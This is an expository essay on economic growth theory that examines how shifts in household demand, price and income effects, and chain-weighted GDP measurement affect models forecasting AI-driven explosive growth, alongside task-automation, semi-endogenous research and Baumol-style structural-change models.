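# Demand composition and forecasts of AI-driven explosive growth

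## Background: growth forecasts, budget shares and the single final good

Several economists argue that artificial intelligence could raise the growth rate of world output about tenfold, because firms could build machines that do human work much faster than the human workforce can grow. Most of the models behind that argument have a single product, which people can either consume or invest. Real households buy many products and shift their spending among them as prices fall and incomes rise. Whether this matters for the forecasts depends on what happens if machines make most things a thousand times cheaper. Gross domestic product (GDP, the total value of what a country produces in a year) might rise a thousandfold, or spending might move to the things that machines have not made cheap.

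Computing offers a partial precedent. A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, as Jones (2026) points out in *AI and Our Economic Future*. Computers' share of income in US private business has also stayed small. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that it rose to about 4.3 percent in the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Chips became plentiful, but their price fell faster than their number grew.

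Most of this literature defines explosive growth as output growth of 30 percent a year or more. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) count a year as explosive if real gross world product exceeds 130 percent of its highest previous level, which excludes rebounds from disasters. US income per person has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Income doubles in 35 years at that rate, but in under three years at 30 percent, which would raise it a thousandfold in about 26 years. Erdil and Besiroglu also specify that they mean measured output, the figure that a competent statistical agency would publish, so their forecast depends partly on how agencies add up different goods.

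### Prices, incomes and the household budget

A household with a weekly budget of 100 might spend 60 on machine-made goods, such as packaged food, clothes and appliances, and 40 on services that people perform, such as haircuts, childcare and music lessons. Its budget shares would then be 60 percent for goods and 40 percent for services.

Now let the price of the goods halve. The household will buy more goods relative to services, and the elasticity of substitution measures how much more. With an elasticity of 0.5, each 1 percent fall in the relative price of goods raises the ratio of goods to services by about 0.5 percent. In the simplest demand system, which economists call CES (constant elasticity of substitution), a good's budget share is proportional to (p/P)^(1−σ), where p is the good's price, P is the household's overall price index and σ is the elasticity. Matsuyama and Ushchev (2017),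 in *Beyond CES*, spell out what follows:

- If σ is below 1, the goods are complements. The share of a good falls when it gets cheaper, because the household does not buy enough extra units to make up for the lower price.
- If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and the cheaper good takes a larger share.
- If σ is exactly 1, the shares do not move at all.

With σ at 0.5, the household in the example needs about 68 to reach its old standard of living after the price cut. It would spend 35 on goods and 33 on services, so the goods share falls from 60 to 51 percent. This is the price effect, the change in a budget share caused by relative prices alone, with real income held fixed. With σ at 2, the same price cut would raise the goods share to 75 percent.

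The household still has 32 left over, and what it does with the money is the income effect. The effect is easier to see if prices stay put and the budget doubles from 100 to 200. One possibility is that the household doubles everything and spends 120 on goods and 80 on services. Its demand is then homothetic, meaning that budget shares do not depend on income. The other possibility is that it spends, say, 100 on each. Services have gone from 40 to 50 percent of the budget, and demand is nonhomothetic. Services are a luxury here and goods a necessity. Food is the everyday case of a necessity, and one reason why farming employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2 percent now, as the economist Alex Imas recalls in *What will be scarce?*

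An Engel curve plots a household's spending on one good against its income. Under homothetic demand the curve is a straight line through the origin, but under nonhomothetic demand it can have a very different shape. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell describes a simple hypothetical economy in which people can buy machine output or human labor. A person spends nothing on human labor until their budget reaches 38 percent of the average. As their budget grows without limit, labor's share of it rises toward about five sixths.

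These shifts affect the labor share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. Jones and Tonetti put its average in US private business since 1950 at 65 percent, and their figures imply 58 percent for 2023. Suppose workers earn 40 cents of every dollar the household spends on goods and 80 cents of every dollar it spends on services. If the household spends 60 on goods and 40 on services, workers receive 56 out of 100. If its budget doubles and demand is homothetic, the split stays the same and workers receive 112 out of 200, still 56 percent. If the household instead divides the larger budget evenly, workers receive 120, or 60 percent, so the change in demand raises the labor share without any change in technology. Automation may also be reducing the amount workers earn from each dollar spent on goods and services, in which case the overall labor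 share could rise or fall.

Substitution also happens inside production, between the tasks that go into a product. Here σ_C is the elasticity of substitution between goods that consumers buy, and σ_T is the elasticity between tasks. Most growth modelers represent bottlenecks through σ_T. Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a fraction s of GDP, with everything else unchanged. GDP would be multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ_T/(1−σ_T)). For software, about 2 percent of GDP, the gain is roughly 2 percent when σ_T is 0.5. For cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, the gain is 18 percent when σ_T is 0.3 and 50 percent when it is 0.5. At 0.75 output more than triples, and at 1 the gain is infinite. The result is therefore very sensitive to σ_T, which is hard to measure, and the same will be true of σ_C.

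### One good for everything

The single final good is a modeling shortcut. A production function, Y = F(X₁, X₂, …), combines tasks or inputs into one good, called output. People consume part of it, and the rest becomes capital for next year's production. Seed corn is the nearest real example, since a farmer can eat it or plant it. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, the same Y is used for consumption, ordinary machines and the computers that do human work.

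Y combines goods in two steps. The first combines all consumer goods into "consumption". The second combines consumption with capital goods, which fixes their relative price, so making a new machine always means giving up the same amount of consumption. Trammell attributes the second step to simplicity and to the fact that the two prices moved together until fairly recently. In recent decades, capital goods have become noticeably cheaper relative to consumer goods. With one production function for everything, labor can keep a high share only while it is a bottleneck in making both machines and consumer goods. With separate functions, labor could keep a high share even if robots built robots unaided, as long as consumer goods such as concerts still needed musicians.

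Convenience explains much of the first merger too. Matsuyama and Ushchev note that if all households have the same homothetic preferences, an economist can replace the households with one hypothetical consumer and study relative prices without worrying about income. Multi-sector growth models also need homothetic demand to settle into balanced growth, the steady path economists like to start from.

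Adding different goods into one quantity called "consumption" strictly requires households to have identical, homothetic preferences. For example, suppose one household spends 60 on goods and 40 on services, while another spends 100 on each. If the price of goods halves, the first household's old basket costs 70, a saving of 30 percent, and the second's costs 150, a saving of 25 percent. Converting their joint spending of 300 into a quantity of consumption means dividing it by a price index, but the two households have different indexes. A single household has the same problem over time, because its index changes as it gets richer. Homothetic preferences stop the index from depending on income. The preferences also have to be identical, because two households with fixed but different budget shares would still need two indexes, and total consumption would depend on how income is divided between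 them.

Some aggregation is possible under weaker conditions. If relative prices never changed, one could add up any basket at those prices, whatever people's tastes, but automation is likely to change relative prices. Lozada explains, in a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, that whether the theory of a single consumer carries over to a whole market also depends partly on whether each consumer's Engel curves are linear. If the curves are linear and parallel across households, moving money from one household to another leaves total demand unchanged. But budget shares can still change as everyone gets richer, so this condition does not justify assuming a single good.

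Treating output as a single final good can be a reasonable simplification. When incomes grow 2 percent a year and the forecast covers a decade, budget shares may not change enough to matter. A forecast in which incomes rise a hundredfold depends much more on that simplification.

### How GDP adds up different goods

Statistical agencies measure the output of many goods, so they need weights to combine them. They used to value every year's output at the prices of one base year. US statisticians now use chain-weighting, which computes each year's change with weights from two adjacent years and links the changes together (Bureau of Economic Analysis glossary, *Chain-type indexes*). The formula is the Fisher index, the geometric mean of an index with the earlier period's weights and one with the later period's (Brookings Institution, 2018). For small changes, GDP growth is very close to the average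 of the goods' growth rates, weighted by their current shares of spending.

*Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (Jones 2002) illustrates this with an economy that makes computers and oranges. Consumers always spend half their income on each. Computer output grows 10 percent a year and orange output doesn't grow. Chain-weighted GDP grows at a steady 5 percent a year. At fixed base-year prices, growth would rise toward 10 percent, because computers would make up more and more of measured output even though consumers still spent half their income on oranges. The gap can be large in practice. US growth in 1998 was 6.6 percent at fixed base-year prices and just under 4 percent with chain-weighting.

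The shares are constant in Jones's example. They shrink in an economy made up of households like the one described earlier, which initially spend 60 percent of their budgets on goods and have a σ_C of 0.5, with homothetic demand. In this example, the price of goods halves every year for ten years, while money income and the price of services stay constant.

| Year | Price of goods | Budget share of goods | GDP growth over the next year |
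|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60% | 47% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 43% | 31% |
| 5 | 1/32 | 21% | 14% |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 4% | 3% |

Goods end up a thousand times cheaper, and GDP rises a little less than sixfold. Growth is explosive for three years and then fades, although the price of goods keeps falling at the same rate. At fixed base-year prices, the same economy would appear to have grown 47-fold. The result depends on σ_C. If it were 1, goods would keep their 60 percent budget share and GDP would grow 51 percent a year, reaching more than sixty times its starting level after a decade. An income effect in favor of services would instead shrink the share of goods sooner.

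AI is currently sold in huge volumes at collapsing prices. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) treat American AI as a separate economy that trades with the rest of the country. They estimate that its real output, adjusted for quality, rose about 740-fold between 2023 and 2025. Its output in dollars rose from $42 billion to $251 billion, about the revenue of the US passenger airlines. If all of the quality improvement had passed into final output, it would have added at most 2 percentage points to US real GDP in 2024 and 4 in 2025. The 740-fold estimate deserves some caution because the quality adjustment relies on benchmark scores, whose link to economic value is uncertain. Korinek and McKelvey also doubt that the pattern will last. Once AI competes with human wages and no longer mainly with last year's AI, its price may fall more slowly, and its share of spending could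 then grow along with its volume.

The chain-weighted real components of GDP do not sum to real GDP. The ratio of a component to the total is therefore not a true share and could in principle exceed 100 percent, so budget shares have to be calculated from spending in current dollars.

Chain-weighted growth measures how much better off people are only if preferences are homothetic and tastes are stable, as Baqaee and Burstein (2023) show in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*. The single final good needs the same sort of condition. For the United States the error has been modest so far. Jaravel and Lashkari (2022), in *Measuring growth in consumer welfare with income-dependent preferences*, find that allowing for income-dependent demand lowers annual growth in real consumption between 1955 and 2019 by 0.18 percentage points. That is tiny next to a threshold of 30 percent,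 which in any case applies to measured output. Still, either GDP or welfare could grow explosively without the other.

### What people buy, and whether they buy it at all

A shift in the composition of demand is different from a shortage of demand, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose an economy produces output worth 200. If households spend 100 on goods and 100 on services where they used to spend 120 and 80, the composition has changed but all the output is still sold. If households and firms together want to buy only 150, a quarter of the output goes unsold, and firms cut production and jobs.

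Imas describes how AI might cause the second problem. Displaced workers would lack the money to buy what they want, while the owners of capital, who have the money, would already own everything they want. This cannot happen in the standard growth models, because whatever people do not consume automatically becomes investment. The two problems are connected in one way. If wealthy owners tire of machine-made goods but still want things that other people make or do for them, their spending shifts to those things instead of falling, and some of it goes to workers as wages. Imas expects this shift, arguing that the desire for status and exclusivity is hard to satisfy.

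A change in the composition of demand can slow growth without any shortage of total demand. In the ten-year example above, growth falls from 47 percent to 3 percent even though households spend their entire income every year and nobody is out of work for lack of customers.

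## Growth theory with one final good: how automation produces an explosion

The household example assumed that machine-made goods get cheaper. Growth economists derive that fall in price from two processes, automating work and inventing better technology. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) combined the two in a framework that many later models of AI and growth extend.

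### Tasks, machines and the labor share

They start from an older model by Joseph Zeira, in which producing output requires many tasks. Workers do each task until someone invents a machine for it, and then capital does it. Zeira's production function multiplies the tasks together, which sets the task elasticity σ_T to 1. Capital's share of income then equals β, the fraction of tasks that machines do, and output per worker grows at g/(1−β), where g is the growth rate of technology. With g at 1 percent, growth is 1.5 percent a year when machines do a third of the tasks and 3 percent when they do two thirds. If this model were right, two centuries of automation would have raised both growth and capital's share, but neither changed much in the United States through most of the twentieth century.

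Aghion and colleagues get around this by making the tasks complements. Output is

Y = A × (∫ X_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ_T − 1)/σ_T

where X_i is the amount of task i that gets done, the tasks run from 0 to 1, and A is the general level of technology. When σ_T is below 1, ρ is negative and scarce tasks drag the total down. At σ_T = 0.5, for instance, output is A times the harmonic mean of the tasks, so a large amount of one cannot make up for a tiny amount of another.

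One unit of capital or one worker produces one unit of a task. Machines can do only the automated fraction β, and people do the rest. Spread evenly, the capital stock K supplies K/β units of each automated task, and the workforce L supplies L/(1−β) units of each remaining one. Substituting these amounts gives

Y = A × [β(K/β)^ρ + (1−β)(L/(1−β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In a competitive market each factor earns what its last unit adds to output. Capital's income relative to labor's is then

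capital share / labor share = (β/(1−β))^(1/σ_T) × (L/K)^((1−σ_T)/σ_T)

Automating more tasks raises β and shifts income toward capital. But accumulating more capital per worker makes machine work cheaper, and with σ_T below 1, that shifts income back toward labor. If machines do half of the tasks and σ_T is 0.5, increasing capital per worker from 2 units to 4 raises labor's share of income from 67 to 80 percent.

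The table shows three economies, each with σ_T = 0.5, A = 1, and just enough capital to keep labor's share at two thirds.

| Tasks that machines do | Capital per worker | Output per worker | Cost of a unit of machine work relative to human work | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 1/4 | 67% |
| 90% | 162 | 67 | 1/324 | 67% |
| 99% | 19,602 | 6,667 | 1/39,204 | 67% |

In the last row, people do one task in a hundred and still earn two thirds of all income, because everything else depends on that task and machine work has become almost free. Labor's share is this high only with a great deal of capital. If machines did 90 percent of the tasks with only 20 units of capital per worker, labor's share would be about 20 percent.

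Whether an economy accumulates enough capital depends on saving and on the pace of automation. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth settles at that fraction divided by (1−σ_T), so automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year yields growth of 2 percent when σ_T is 0.5. Capital's share starts at zero and levels off at about a third, even though the fraction of tasks left to people falls toward zero. A calculation with round numbers gives the same share. If the economy invests 21 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year and grows at 2 percent, its capital stock settles at three times annual output, which makes capital's share one third when σ_T is 0.5.

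The review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) explains why automation helps labor in this model. Each time the set of human tasks halves, the same workforce can put twice as much labor into each remaining task, while capital is spread over more tasks. Automation therefore has the same effect as making labor more productive and capital less so. But if automation gets too far ahead of capital accumulation, machines become the scarce factor and labor's share falls toward zero. In the example with 21 percent investment, this happens if machines take over more than 8 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Growth would then be 16 percent, the rate at which the stock of machines could grow if machines did all the work.

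Growth could also accelerate for decades while national accounts show a steady labor share. In another simulation by Aghion and colleagues, A rises by 2 percent a year and automation proceeds at a pace that keeps factor shares constant for 150 years. Growth accelerates throughout. Output growth in that case equals the growth of A plus β times the growth of capital, so a given improvement in technology has a larger effect as β rises.

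When machines do every task, the formula becomes Y = AK and labor is no longer a bottleneck. If A is constant, output grows exponentially at a rate set by saving. If A rises, the growth rate keeps rising, because each generation of machines builds the next one faster. With σ_T below 1, labor remains the limiting factor until every task is automated. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, so the large gains come late.

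### Ideas that get harder to find

So far A has risen for no stated reason. In semi-endogenous growth models it rises because people do research, and research gets harder as knowledge advances. The standard equation for the growth rate of technology is

g_A = R^λ × A^(φ−1)

R is research input, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress, and at lower values some of the extra effort is duplication. The exponent φ−1 measures how existing knowledge affects further progress. If φ is below 1, each percentage point of growth takes more research than the last.

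For g_A to stay constant, R^λ has to grow as fast as A^(1−φ), which gives the long-run growth rate

g_A = λ × g_R / (1−φ)

The ratio λ/(1−φ) therefore determines how much technology growth a given growth rate of research input can sustain. Trammell and Korinek take a value of about one third from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who compared research effort with productivity growth. At that value, research input growing 3 percent a year sustains technology growth of 1 percent a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, technology growth eventually falls to zero.

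Aghion and colleagues also apply the task model to research. Automating research tasks once raises the level of technology but doesn't change long-run growth, because human researchers are still the scarce input. Continuous automation raises long-run growth for the same reason as in production. A fixed number of scientists concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so effective research input keeps growing.

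Now let machines do all of the research while people remain necessary for production. R becomes capital, and capital grows with output, which in turn grows with technology and population. Putting g_R = g_A + g_L into the long-run formula, where g_L is population growth, gives

g_A = λ × g_L / (1 − φ − λ)

If λ/(1−φ) is one third, replacing every scientist in the world raises technology growth only from a third of population growth to half of it. With population growing 1 percent a year, that is an increase from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

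Growth during the transition could be much faster than this long-run rate. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software became as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers today. The capacity of the chips has been doubling about every ten months. Such a surge in research might also bring forward the automation of production, so a temporary acceleration could have permanent effects.

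### The conditions for infinite output

The formula no longer holds if λ is greater than 1−φ. Better technology then raises research input more than it raises research difficulty, so growth speeds up without limit and output becomes infinite in finite time.

As a numerical example of such a path, suppose that technology, A, starts at 1 and initially grows 2 percent a year, that its growth rate is proportional to the square root of A, and that output rises one for one with A. Then dA/dt = 0.02 × A^1.5, which has the solution A = 1/(1 − 0.01t)², where t is in years. After 50 years the economy is four times as large and growing at 4 percent a year. Growth reaches 20 percent in year 90 and crosses the 30 percent threshold in year 93. Output becomes infinite in year 100. Some constraint missing from the equation would bind before then, but for most of the century the acceleration would be easy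 to mistake for an ordinary period of strong growth.

The main cases are these:

| What machines do | Condition | Long-run result with a single final good |
|---|---|---|
| Some production tasks | σ_T below 1 | Labor remains a bottleneck |
| All production | Technology fixed | Exponential growth at a rate set by saving |
| All production | Technology grows at a constant rate | Growth rises without limit but stays finite at every date |
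| All research, with people still needed in production | λ < 1−φ | Faster exponential growth, if population grows |
| All research, with people still needed in production | λ > 1−φ | Infinite output in finite time |
| All production and all research | Semi-endogenous ideas, no resource limits | Infinite output in finite time, however fast ideas get harder to find |

Partial automation can also produce an explosion if σ_T is exactly 1. Write β for the automated fraction of production tasks and β_R for the automated fraction of research tasks, and let population be constant. The condition is then

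β_R / (1−β) > (1−φ) / λ

The original proof contained an error, which Trammell found and repaired. Jones's *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026) includes a shorter proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. It replaces capital and technology with the powers K^(1−β) and A^(1−φ), which removes the diminishing returns within each equation. Technology then raises capital, and capital raises technology. If each round of this feedback produces a larger increase than the one that started it, the growth of technology eventually exceeds some constant times a positive power of its own level. The numerical case above is an equation of this kind, so its solution reaches infinity in finite time.

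With λ/(1−φ) at one third, the right-hand side is 3. If machines do 80 percent of production tasks, they must also do more than 60 percent of research tasks to cause an explosion. If they do 90 percent of production tasks, the threshold for research falls to 30 percent. If they do less than two thirds of production tasks, even fully automating research isn't enough. These thresholds assume that σ_T equals 1, which favors an explosion. If tasks were complements, the remaining human tasks would limit growth.

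They also depend on one economy-wide estimate of how hard research is, and estimates vary a lot. Trammell and Korinek report a ratio of about three fifths after Ekerdt and Wu's adjustment for the falling average ability of researchers as the profession expands. AI could avoid that decline by running copies of its best model. In semiconductors the ratio is around 5, if the industry has not relied on discoveries made elsewhere. For AI software, evidence from language and vision models suggests a ratio above 1. Fully automated software research could therefore satisfy the condition for an explosion in software quality even though the economy as a whole does not.

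In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out how such differences combine. In their semi-endogenous model, research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. The model has two feedback loops: a technological loop, in which discoveries in one field speed up research in another, and an economic loop, in which higher output increases spending on research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The condition in the simpler model has the same two parts. Its numerator β_R measures how strongly capital feeds into research, and dividing by (1−β) adds the effect of higher output on capital.

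Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. When machines do all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the simulation produces a singularity within six years. The 5 percent is far below the thresholds of 60 and 80 percent above. Much of the difference plausibly comes from software, where ideas have been getting harder to find much more slowly than in the economy at large. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks between tasks do not overturn the result, provided that automation advances fast enough. That condition matters because the disagreement over σ_T is about what happens when a few tasks are hard to automate.

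Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the standard idea equation is missing a parameter. With λ above zero, enough researchers can make technology advance at any speed. Trammell finds this implausible because improvements need testing and some tests have to wait for the results of others. No number of today's engineers, for example, could double the productivity of a robot factory within ten minutes. Better tools for dividing and recombining work can raise this limit on the speed of progress. If the tools improve as fast as research input grows, the usual conclusion still holds. If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, the explosion comes later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate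 once but not cause it to keep rising. Historical growth rates cannot show which case applies, because there were seldom enough human researchers to reach the limit.

Bottlenecks can also remain after every task is automated. Aghion and colleagues point out that computing speed has risen by a factor of about 10¹¹ since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient and face thermodynamic limits. If an essential task improves slowly even when machines do it, that task eventually determines growth. Attempts to quantify how far automation could raise output include work by Jones and Tonetti, the GATE model from the research group Epoch AI, and *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026).

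### What holds across models

Trammell and Korinek find that if machines become good enough substitutes for people in production generally, growth rises dramatically and labor's share falls toward zero under almost any standard assumptions. In the simplest case, machines are perfect substitutes for people and output is AK + BL, where B is the productivity of a worker. Labor's share, BL/(AK + BL), then falls toward zero as machines accumulate.

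The return on capital rises with A. Under the usual assumptions about how willing people are to postpone consumption, they cannot reduce their saving fast enough to stop growth from accelerating.

Natural resources slow growth more effectively, though perhaps not by much. Their share of income is currently below 5 percent. If it stayed fixed at 5 percent and the rest went to machines, the same rate of technological progress would produce steady growth at more than ten times the present rate. An economy growing at 2 percent would instead grow at about 27 percent, just under the threshold for explosive growth. Resources could limit growth more strongly in the long run if they and machines turn out to be complements, but Trammell and Korinek still expect growth to accelerate for a substantial period before that limit binds.

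They are much less sure about research alone, for the reasons given above, and about wages. Workers receive a shrinking share of a growing total, so their pay could rise or fall. If machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people, and resources are not a constraint, wages rise quickly even as labor's share disappears. With perfect substitution and a fixed resource, improvements that benefit only machines drive wages toward zero. Trammell and Korinek kept this ambiguity in the version published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026.

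All of these results describe the income generated when people and machines produce output. Household preferences about what to buy with that income appear to play no part.

### The household inside the production function

Demand composition does play a part, because the production function can also be read as a description of demand. Aghion and colleagues introduce their main equation by saying "Gross domestic product is a CES combination of goods," and a few lines later they call the same quantities tasks. Zeira had treated them as intermediate goods. Aghion and colleagues write that "both interpretations have merit" and use both.

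Suppose each X_i is a finished good, made either entirely by machines or entirely by people. The formula for output then becomes a household's utility function, and σ_T becomes σ_C. A machine-made good costs what a unit of capital earns, r, and a human-made good costs a wage, w. By the rule for CES budget shares, the household's spending on machine-made goods relative to human-made goods is

β/(1−β) × (r/w)^(1−σ_C)

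Relative prices depend in turn on how much of each good the economy can supply. Accounting for this gives the earlier formula for capital's share relative to labor's. The algebra is identical, so we couldn't tell from the behavior of total output or factor shares which reading is correct.

In the second row of the table, machines produce 90 percent of the kinds of goods, and a machine-made good costs 1/324 as much as a human-made one. The household buys 18 times as much of each machine-made good as of each human-made one, and there are nine times as many kinds of machine-made goods. Even so, it spends only half as much on machine-made goods as on human-made goods (9 × 18/324 = 0.5). Labor keeps two thirds of income because two thirds of the household's money goes to things that people make. This is the price effect from the household example, and the growth models already include it. Aghion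 and colleagues write that with an elasticity below one "the price effects dominate," which describes consumers with inelastic demand as much as firms short of workers.

The model has no income effect on factor shares, because general technology A appears in the formula for output but not in the formula for those shares. Suppose A rises tenfold while β, K and L stay the same. Every good becomes ten times as plentiful, real income rises tenfold and relative prices do not change. CES preferences of this kind are homothetic, so the household divides its budget as before, whatever the value of σ_C. If human-made goods were luxuries, the same tenfold gain would raise labor's share. Aghion and colleagues mention at the start that automation might interact with nonhomothetic demand to shrink farming and manufacturing, but their model includes only price effects.

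The choice of reading also affects which evidence is relevant. Jones and Tonetti cite Young's estimate of about 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor within industries. That estimate concerns how firms produce a given product, so it is little help in predicting whether a family would give up restaurant meals for better video games. A realistic model would have two layers, with tasks combining into goods and goods combining into a standard of living. Jones and Tonetti tried adding a second layer, in which inventors could create new varieties of goods, but set it aside because it complicated the model substantially and delivered many of the same predictions. That may well be true of a homothetic second layer, but a nonhomothetic one would add a force that their present model does not contain.

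Complete automation also means something different for goods than for tasks. Automating every task is an engineering milestone that AI may reach, but automating every good also requires consumers to accept a machine-made version of everything, including live music and childcare. If they insist on people for 1 percent of the kinds of goods, β can never exceed 99 percent, and labor remains a bottleneck however capable machines become. In this model, a permanent preference for some human work therefore rules out infinite output but still allows decades of explosive growth. Starting from the first row of the table, with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited machine output would raise total output about 3,750-fold before the human-made goods stopped further growth. Reaching that level would take 31 years at 30 percent growth a year.

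Under the goods reading, one production function for everything means that every new machine contains the same mixture of goods as the household's basket. That mixture includes services such as haircuts and piano lessons, which aren't needed to build a data center. In all three rows of the table, human labor makes up two thirds of the cost of a new robot. An economy that could build machines from machine-made goods alone would accumulate capital much faster.

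Trammell and Korinek examine such an economy, in which machines reproduce themselves without human help, while consumer goods need both capital and labor, combined with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. If capital's exponent in making consumer goods is one third and the capital stock grows 30 percent a year, consumption grows 10 percent a year and labor keeps a constant share. GDP growth lies between the two rates, depending on the share of spending that goes to investment. With an elasticity below 1, consumption grows only as fast as labor becomes more productive, however quickly the machines multiply. Trammell and Korinek set aside the case where the elasticity is 1 because the constant labor share depends on that exact value. They add that theory cannot predict the relative prices of the "old-fashioned services provided by humans" after full automation, and note that people still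 spend money on horses and sailboats.

The elasticity between research tasks cannot be reinterpreted as a consumer preference, because nobody consumes the separate tasks of a chip designer. It describes how research is done. Household demand can affect research only through the resources available for it. A shift of spending toward human-made goods could weaken what Davidson and colleagues call the economic loop, by slowing the growth of output that pays for research. Their technological loop, in which better software designs better software, does not depend directly on household spending. AI could therefore improve explosively while consumers spent most of their money on things it had not made cheaper.

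## Structural-change theory: how prices and incomes move spending between sectors

Baumol's theory of uneven progress, set out in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), divides economic activities by the role labor plays in them. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how many hours of work went into it, so manufacturers can keep cutting those hours. In teaching and live music, the labor is itself the product. A half-hour performance by a horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and critics and audiences would not welcome an attempt to reduce it.

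### Cost disease and the slowest sector

Baumol's model has two sectors and no capital. Output per hour is constant in the stagnant sector and grows at a rate r in the progressive one. Wages are the same in both and rise with productivity in the progressive sector. The cost per unit of progressive output therefore stays constant, while the cost per unit of stagnant output rises without limit, an effect known as the cost disease.

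What happens to spending depends on demand. If σ_C is 1, people keep spending the same fraction of their income on the stagnant product, so they buy less and less of it relative to everything else. Baumol thought that handmade furniture and stately houses were already going this way. If people instead keep consuming the two products in fixed proportions, workers have to leave the progressive sector, and total output grows at

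r / (1 + K × e^(rt))

where K is the initial number of stagnant-sector workers for each progressive-sector worker. Dividing by the term in brackets is the same as multiplying r by the fraction of workers still in the progressive sector. Labor is the only cost, so that fraction is also the sector's share of spending, and the formula gives the same answer as chain-weighting.

Suppose half of the workers start in each sector. With r at 2 percent, growth begins at 1 percent a year and falls to about 0.5 percent after 50 years. With r at 30 percent, it begins at 15 percent and falls to 1.4 percent after ten years. Total output can at most double in either case, because the stagnant sector starts with half of the workers and can at most employ all of them.

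Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption. Baumol suggested that they might hold because demand for the stagnant product is insensitive to price or rises strongly with income, or because governments subsidize the product. Later models separate the price and income explanations.

Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, keep only the price mechanism. Their economy has many consumer goods, and one sector, labelled manufacturing, also makes the capital goods. All sectors have the same production function, except that each sector i has its own productivity growth rate γ_i. Consumers have homothetic CES preferences.

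If productivity grows 3 percent a year in manufacturing and 1 percent in services, manufactured goods get 2 percent cheaper each year relative to services. With σ_C at 0.5, consumers respond by buying only 1 percent more of them. Manufacturers can make 2 percent more per worker but sell only 1 percent more, so they need 1 percent fewer workers (all of this relative to services). For any two sectors i and j that produce only consumer goods, the rule is

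growth of employment in i relative to j = (1 − σ_C) × (γ_j − γ_i)

If σ_C is 1, the extra sales exactly offset the extra productivity, and no work moves between sectors. If it is above 1, work moves toward the fast-improving sector. The value of σ_C can depend on how finely one divides the goods. Ngai and Pissarides mention typewriters and word processors, which are such close substitutes that work should move to the product that improves faster. Broad categories such as manufactures and services can still be complements.

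When the saving rate is steady, a consumer sector gains workers only if its productivity grows more slowly than γ̄, the spending-weighted average for all consumer goods. That average falls as spending moves toward slow sectors, so one sector after another ends up with above-average productivity growth and starts to lose workers. A sector with middling productivity growth may gain workers for decades before it loses them. Manufacturing employment followed this path in the 16 rich countries that the economic historian Angus Maddison studied. In the limit, only the slowest-improving consumer sector and the sector that makes capital goods employ a significant fraction of the workforce.

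### What happens to total growth

Baumol expected growth to decline toward zero. Ngai and Pissarides reach a different conclusion because their workers use machines. Every sector in their model combines capital and labor with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Their equations imply that real consumption per person grows at

γ̄ + α × g_k

where g_k is the growth rate of capital per worker and α is capital's exponent in production. Suppose the last surviving consumer sector makes no technical progress at all, so that γ̄ falls to zero. If α is one third and capital per worker grows 3 percent a year, consumption still grows 1 percent a year. Stagnant producers get more equipment every year, and the equipment helps them.

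This seems a fair description of hospitals and restaurants, but a quintet can't play more concerts by buying more horns. For services where the labor is the product, Baumol's model without capital is closer to the truth.

Measured growth also depends on the units used to value output. Ngai and Pissarides find steady aggregate growth when they value output in units of manufactured goods, the same units they use for capital. They argue that the choice of units makes little difference in practice because sector shares change slowly, and they show that their series for US income per person since 1929 is almost indistinguishable from the chain-weighted one. The two measures could diverge in a fast-growing economy.

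This example uses their model with manufacturing productivity growing 20 percent a year, no progress in the surviving consumer sector and α at one third. Capital loses 5 percent of its value each year, and people discount the future at 2 percent a year. Output valued in manufactured goods then grows 30 percent a year, which meets the threshold for explosive growth. Consumption grows 10 percent a year and investment takes just under a third of output, so chain-weighted GDP, the measure US statisticians use, grows about 16 percent a year, only about half the threshold.

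*Capital Deepening and Nonbalanced Economic Growth* (Acemoglu and Guerrieri, 2008) shows that spending can shift between sectors even if technology improves at the same rate in all of them. In its two-sector model, one sector is more capital-intensive, so its output grows more when capital per worker rises. If the elasticity of substitution between the two products is below 1, the capital-intensive product's share of spending then shrinks, and capital and labor both move to the labor-intensive sector.

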